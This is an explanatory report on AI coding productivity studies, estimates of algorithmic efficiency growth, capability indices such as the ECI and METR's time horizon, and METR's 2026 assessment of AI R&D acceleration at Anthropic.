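### Field experiments at companies

Earlier trials had mostly found gains. In the largest, Cui and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable speedup. This is consistent with METR's result, since all of METR's developers were senior and knew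 their code well.

The gain varied between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases of 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture in weekly pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Both ranges are below the overall 26%, so that average is not a reliable estimate of what another company would gain.

An internal randomised trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues found that developers worked 21% faster with AI. An earlier experiment, in which developers used Copilot to write a very basic web server, reported a speedup of 56%. Becker and colleagues object that both studies used artificial tasks. Giving everyone the same artificial task makes the comparison cleaner, but AI may do unusually well on a short, self-contained problem that resembles its training data.

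The field experiments used real work but counted output, which AI can increase without making anyone more productive. In METR's trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, but the work took 19% longer than without it. Dividing 1.47 by 1.19 gives roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, so counting lines would have shown a sizeable gain instead of a slowdown.

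Such choices make it difficult to combine studies. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of developer productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not yet allow a simple answer for every setting.

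### More code and finished software

Most projects do not adopt AI at random, so researchers often compare how adopters and non-adopters change over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. If monthly output rises from 100 to 150 among adopters and from 100 to 120 among non-adopters, the estimated effect is a 25% increase (150/120).

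He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied the method to 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified adopters by the Cursor settings files in the projects' code and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor. The gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, added lines rose by 28.6%, but commits (saved sets of changes) did not increase significantly.

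Two other effects lasted: a 30% rise in warnings from an automatic code checker and a 42% rise in a measure of how hard the code is to understand. Much of this increase came from the projects having more code, but their code was also about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects without Cursor.

More complex code slows later work, but the effect seems too small to explain why the gain faded. He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel the benefit of Cursor. They think it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. The increase in output persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. A typical project had a brief burst of output and then returned to its earlier rate, but a project that kept using Cursor may have done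 better.

A settings file shows only that someone tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The estimates therefore compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already commonly included AI. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a larger study with more recent data, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 using records from Jellyfish, an analytics company. Assistants that suggest code had small effects, most of them not statistically significant. After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

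Chen and Stratton counted the work items that firms completed and put into use, and found a small increase that was not statistically significant. Their estimate rules out a rise of more than 12%. A firm that had expected its output to grow as much as its code would therefore have seen at most 12/30, or 40%, of the gain it expected. The count would miss some of the gain if work items had become larger, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this when they predicted how long each item would take an engineer.

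The delay arose in code review. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reported that after firms adopted agents, the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and each change drew 35% more comments. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. Firms responded by increasing the share of staff who review code by 14%. Amdahl's law would limit the gain from faster coding even if review times stayed the same, but here faster coding also slowed review. AI could eventually reduce the reviewers' workload. In March 2026, 80% of the firms had some form of AI review, but AI agents took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests.

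According to Infobae, a study of more than 500,000 GitHub developers by researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania found that the more autonomous the AI tool, the more the growth in code outpaced the growth in software releases.

### Speed and value

People take on more work when some of it becomes faster, as Gustafson pointed out in his reply to Amdahl. Trials with fixed tasks leave out this effect, so METR (2026) separates three quantities: the speedup on the tasks people would have done without AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

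METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer writes eight a day instead of four. With AI, the old day's work would take 6 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work takes 8 hours instead of the 12 it would have taken without AI, a speedup of 1.5.

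The uplift depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. METR assumes that documents and pull requests are worth most in combination:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The value of a day's work then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. In a second example, a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, and the three figures move further apart:

| Measure | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
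|---|---|---|
| Speedup on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speedup on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The speedup on new tasks is the highest because, like Gustafson's scaled speedup, it includes all the time the extra work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI for four hours of a 40-hour week to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9. But if the website is only as useful as five hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the week is worth 41 hours of that work instead of 40, an uplift of 1.025. METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick.

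*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the same order of the three measures from a model of someone who divides their time between tasks to produce as much value as possible. The result also requires that people know how much AI helps with each task, which METR's first trial gives reason to doubt. A developer who wrongly believes AI saves time may move towards tasks on which it wastes time, and the order could then reverse.

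### What technical workers report

Surveys are the most common way to measure how AI affects developers, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), but they usually do not separate speed from value. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about both. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed would be expected to rise more than value if people had taken on extra work of lower value, and METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff count the time their new tasks would have taken without AI, so their self-reports may be too high for the same reason.

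On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. That is an estimated increase of 54% in the first year and a forecast increase of 25% in the second.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Participants in its first trial overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points, and METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains for the same people. METR's own employees reported the smallest increases in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about that trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI.

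The answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only 3% of responses for poor quality. They could still be inaccurate, because someone with a mistaken impression of AI's effect can repeat it in every answer. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is compatible with a substantial benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value.

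METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold uplift on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. Two others described abilities that did not match what METR knew of current agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the quantity of work had grown more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

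## Historical series of AI efficiency and capability

The growth models described earlier require an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises each year across the whole field. No trial or survey measures this rate, so researchers infer it from series of released AI models. Their estimates range from under 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Efficiency as a remainder

Economists have the same problem with technology. They measure how much output grew, subtract what extra labour and machinery can explain, and credit the remainder to better technology. For AI, capability takes the place of output, and training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), takes the place of labour and machinery. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the formula

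C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models from one family, which share data and algorithms but differ in compute, gives k. Differences in capability that compute cannot explain are attributed to b.

In an invented example, one model uses 10^24 FLOP and scores 1.60, and a second, released a year later, uses four times as much compute and scores 2.13. If k is 0.168, the extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.233 of the 0.53 points gained, which leaves 0.297 for better methods. Gaining those 0.297 points with the old methods would have taken e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9 times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency rose 5.9-fold in a year. Ho and colleagues estimated both 0.168 and 0.297 from real models and put the yearly gain at about 6-fold.

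The estimated gain depends heavily on k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. For the two invented models, a k of 0.20 implies a 3.5-fold gain and a k of 0.12 implies a 21-fold gain. A lower k means that methods account for more of the capability and that each of those points corresponds to more compute. Across the three families, the estimates for real models range from no gain to 50-fold a year, and each family has only four models.

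### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate is older. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted

loss = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. The best-fitting growth rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3-fold a year.

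Anson Ho, who led both studies, raised his best guess to 10-fold in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
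| Mostly pretraining, measured on benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| All training, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Catching up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | – |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. The 3-fold figure covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later work such as teaching a model to reason at length, which Epoch AI counts as a one-time gain of about 10-fold on some benchmarks. Matching an existing model is also easier than reaching its level first, because a later developer can copy methods or train on a stronger model's output. One objection to the MIRI estimate is that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, make later ones look efficient by comparison. The estimate's author replied that steep slopes also appear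 in capability ranges without those models.

The rest of the spread is mostly noise. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a 5-fold efficiency gain per month, or 244 million-fold per year. The statistical models avoid such absurd results, but they assume that all companies have equally good methods on any given date, which Ho calls clearly false. One critic calculated that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate to as little as one-ninth of the 2024 study's estimate.

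A simpler comparison gives some support to the estimates in the middle of the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. The true rate is probably several-fold a year, but no single figure is very reliable.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A gain of nearly 3-fold a year compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind this gain. They started from a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, including the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the way the network represents word order. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

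Most of the changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the main type of language network before the Transformer) with the Transformer, multiply to 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9, so the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for three things they did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time) brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

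They found much of it by training models of several sizes. No model can reduce the loss below 1.9, and the loss above that level fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, this ratio rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one.

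The other large gain came from a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training data. Developers had followed a 2020 recommendation to use most extra compute to add parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. The old rule becomes more wasteful in very large runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They estimate gains of 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the new rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, which is 15% of the assumed 22,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, they account for 81% of the assumed gain, and the Transformer and the new rule make up 88% of that share.

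The extrapolation is the weak part of the estimate because it spans several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM could also be a weak baseline, like those that inflated claims for new optimisers, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the explained gain in every version of the calculation.

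### What this does to predictions

A company can show progress on such a series without inventing anything. Suppose it trains the same modern design every year with 4.1 times the previous year's compute, the historical trend for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over a standard Transformer would stay constant.

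Extending the historical series to forecast progress on fixed compute would therefore give too high a figure. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that growing scale supplied a factor of 1.63 of the 2.83-fold yearly gain, so new methods supplied the remaining 2.83/1.63 = 1.74. Over three years, extending the series gives a 23-fold gain, but on fixed compute better methods alone would deliver about 5-fold. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach separately estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed, which is close to the 1.74 in this illustration.

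The correction also lowers the return to research, which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on. If research effort triples each year, a 2.83-fold gain in efficiency implies a return of 0.95, and a 1.74-fold gain implies 0.50. Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold gives returns from 0.6 to 3.6, before accounting for uncertainty about the growth of effort.

Evidence from other kinds of software does not narrow this down much. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated returns for several software fields, and Epoch AI describes such estimates as very uncertain, with values both above and below 1. Earlier estimates for language models used the 3-fold rate, which Ho now considers too low. They also credited research effort with gains that came from larger training runs, which biased the estimates upward. Weighing both errors, Ho thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did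 before, but he still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year once AI research is automated.

Limited compute could also stop researchers from finding the best methods. A method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small one, and an automated laboratory with many ideas and few chips would have to rely on small runs. There may be undiscovered methods that bring large gains at any scale, but Ho asks why, if they exist, people have not already found them.

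### Better data and later training

A 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the difference comes from the training data. Developers used to train on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily, add text written by other models and pay for material aimed at particular skills. Surge AI, one supplier of such material, had revenue of over $1 billion.

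Training on another model's output can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving. Ho is not fully convinced by the data explanation, because studies that try to exclude models trained this way still find rapid progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of 3.

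If data is the main source, the compute limit matters less, because a developer can improve data without a larger training run. But data that companies buy from human experts is an outside input, like staff or training compute.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

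If outsiders overestimate the compute used by the newest models, they also underestimate those models' efficiency. In the example above, if the second model had used half as much compute as estimated, the efficiency gain would be 11.7-fold instead of 5.9-fold.

Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The pattern is clearer still for OpenAI's models, in figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

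| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The model with the lowest loss is only third in capability. Reinforcement learning after pretraining produced most of the difference, and an estimate based on pretraining loss would leave out that gain. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's series the same way, saying that its pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Models with equal loss can still differ in compute, because reinforcement learning can use a lot of it.

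Kaplan's figures are hard to reconcile with a strict version of scale dependence, in which better methods bring nothing without larger runs. They do not refute the weaker version, because runs could have grown every year while staying below 10^26 FLOP, and that ceiling applies only to "most" models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

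### How the capability scores work

Efficiency estimates can be no better than the capability scores that go into them. The ECI uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* study, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model needs scores on only some of the benchmarks, because models tested on both an old and a new benchmark place the two on the same scale. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. On the published ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150.

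A benchmark stops being informative once models nearly master it. With D = 2 and α = 3, raising capability from 2 to 2.5 lifts the score from 50% to 82%. Raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the score only from 99.8% to 99.99%, a gain of less than one question on a 400-question test. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, but a test's difficulty is hard to estimate when few models can do it, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest tests are too high.

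A single score also hides differences between models. Claude models do better on coding than their overall scores predict, and worse on a test with images. The weighting of benchmarks is also partly accidental, because splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence.

METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, whose human completion times are known, and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

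The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval spans 15 months of progress, which is too wide to tell whether the model was ahead of the trend. Measuring the horizon at 80% success relies on shorter tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* put the best public models at a little over an hour on that measure, but predicted that niche tasks would increasingly determine the result.

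The two measures agree fairly well where both work. Across models with both scores, the ECI score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing scale has units of equal size, so a steeper line may be due to the tests as much as the models.

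### Faster trends in public models

Most analysts find that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues' method dates the change to April 2024, when the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, an acceleration factor of 1.95. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports almost the same acceleration for the ECI and a smaller one of 40% for the time horizon, beginning in October 2024.

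However, on simulated data without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. Agreement between several measures makes a false alarm less likely here, though they all lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Of the four measures Epoch AI compared, only an index based on WeirdML showed no speedup. WeirdML gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend.

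Public models provide less clear evidence on whether progress sped up again in 2026. On the trend through Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's models gained 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. A single high score could reflect a one-time jump, a faster rate of progress or chance.

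Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists possible reasons for the jump. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that five times the training compute would add about 10 ECI points. That is more than the whole excess over the earlier trend, but price is a poor guide to compute, and the trend already includes some growth in compute. Models may also have learned general skills for working as agents. Todd doubts the remaining explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast.

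As of November, thezvi still considered it valid, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, to read the public models as showing a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

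## Measurements inside AI companies

Only a company's own records cover its unreleased models and the staff, computing power and AI use behind them. METR studied such records at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

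The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, internal surveys, code volumes and spending on AI agents, as thezvi reports. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a small amount of data. METR reached its conclusions independently, but it relied on two Anthropic researchers who spent much of their time collecting and analysing data for it and commenting on the work.

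METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team disagreed internally about how to read the evidence, and would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

This was more than METR's staff had expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If his figure and METR's measure the same thing, the observed gain is at least three times what he predicted.

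### Comparing the slopes

Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its models' AECI scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this method. The acceleration factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. With an earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, which Anthropic had fitted to its models through Claude Opus 4.6, the factor would be 2.1.

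Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it covers newer models. The Indian Express lists three of the newer models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The only older model added was from 2022. If Anthropic also had unusually strong internal models in 2024 or 2025 that the series leaves out, the earlier slope would be too low and the factor too high.

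The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysing the scores. With other methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When the calculation included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for that lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. In that case 1.4 would be the less reliable figure, because it would partly reflect that tuning.

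The shape of the change is also uncertain. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's data rule out a jump with no change in slope, but they do not clearly distinguish a jump plus a steeper slope from a simple doubling of the rate.

### Compute, reasoning models or AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but that alone would not explain it. On a scale like the AECI, compute that grows by the same factor every year adds the same number of points every year, so more compute can steepen the slope only if that factor increases.

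A rough calculation shows how much larger. The calibration described earlier gives about 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. If AECI points are worth about the same, raising the trend from 15 points a year to 29 through compute alone would require

e^((29 − 15)/6.5) = 8.6

times the earlier yearly growth factor. A company whose training compute used to grow fourfold a year would have to expand it about 34-fold a year. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for many parts of training and could check whether anything like this had happened.

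Other possible causes of the acceleration are a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, Rodriguez says these may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

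The guess seems to rest on ruling out alternatives and on a rough match with other evidence. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. It also considered how AI's contribution had grown over time. Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers and little from AI working autonomously.

If AI causes 80% of an increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 2, the rate without that contribution would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.23 and 2.14 for factors of 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's range. These figures exclude any help AI gave before October 2025, because that help is part of the baseline.

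The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has proposed that the change at Anthropic could instead be a benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI's models got a year earlier. The ECI slope of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's slope did not change in this way in 2024, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents were not good enough then.

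This objection weakens the argument from elimination. OpenAI's steeper slope also lasted, so a lasting change does not by itself point to AI-assisted research. The alternative explanation would also account for the smaller factor when METR includes all developers, since the industry had already sped up before October 2025. But METR saw training records and efficiency data that nostalgebraist did not, and may have had good reasons to reject this explanation.

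Later models could help show whether the change in slope came mainly from a new training method or from AI. If a training method caused it, the slope should stay near its new value, as OpenAI's did. If AI is the main cause, each stronger model should raise the slope further, unless new improvements become harder to find at the same pace. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased again, which would favour AI as the cause, but three recent unreleased models are too few to establish that the rates keep rising.

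METR also found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would become significant bottlenecks to further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this result, and its view changed several times during the eleven weeks. Without an obvious bottleneck, further acceleration is possible, but whether it would sustain itself also depends on the return to research. The public part of the assessment gives no new estimate of that return.

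### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% guess and the analysis of bottlenecks, and the conclusions did depend on what was removed.

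METR's comparison of the AECI slopes is therefore easier for readers to check than its reasons for attributing most of the change to AI. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine them. Full publication would let others weigh the evidence, but they might still disagree.

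Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands relative to its safety thresholds.

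The benchmarks also limit the conclusion, because the AECI relies on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to define. But METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

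### Four figures for one company

Anthropic has supplied much larger numbers than 2:

| Increase | What increased | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 52-fold | Speed of training code after an AI model had optimised it | The original code |
| 12-fold | Productivity that staff reported with the best internal model | Work without AI |
| 8-fold | Code merged per person per day | 2021–2024 |
| 1.9-fold | AECI points gained per year | Before October 2025 |

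The 52-fold result comes from a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. The test measures how much one piece of software improves and doesn't account for how long a researcher would have needed to get the same result. The result also depends on the starting code, as it did for the Python program that became 60,000 times as fast. Engineers have already optimised Anthropic's production code, so it can probably be sped up far less.

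The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. It is an average for users of the most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that staff had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Speeding up individuals also does not speed up the company by the same factor.

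Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier estimate of a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. By the same definition, a 12-fold gain would make a 40-hour week with AI worth 480 hours without it.

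Staff may instead mean that they do some of their current tasks 12 times as fast. If those tasks used to fill half their working time, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85 for the old mix of work. The average may also include time saved on what METR calls Cadillac tasks.

Even a true 12-fold uplift would not make research 12 times as fast, because research also depends on experiment compute. Under the rough weighting that Thomas Kwa used, 12 times the labour with unchanged compute gives about 3.9 times the research effort. This is still twice METR's acceleration factor, so either the staff's figure overstates uplift or some other limit prevents much of the gain.

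The baselines also differ. The polls compare today's work with work done without AI, while METR compares today's rate of progress with the rate in a period when Anthropic's staff already used Claude. If the uplift rose from 2x to 4x between that period and today, it would appear as a fourfold gain in a poll, but only the doubling could contribute to METR's factor.

### From code volume to research

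Code volume is the easiest of these figures to count, and Kwa has tried to work out what it implies about research. He argues that researchers would not produce eight times as much code unless it was useful to them. If the new code is as concise and as good as the old, every standard economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude has checked the mathematics but no other person has.

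One can test how much the result depends on the economic model. Let f be the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, s how many times faster coding has become, and σ how easily code can replace other research work. If researchers divide their time to produce as much research as possible, a standard formula gives the growth in code, q, and the uplift, u:

q = s^σ / (f × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − f)

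u = (f × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − f)^(1/(σ − 1))

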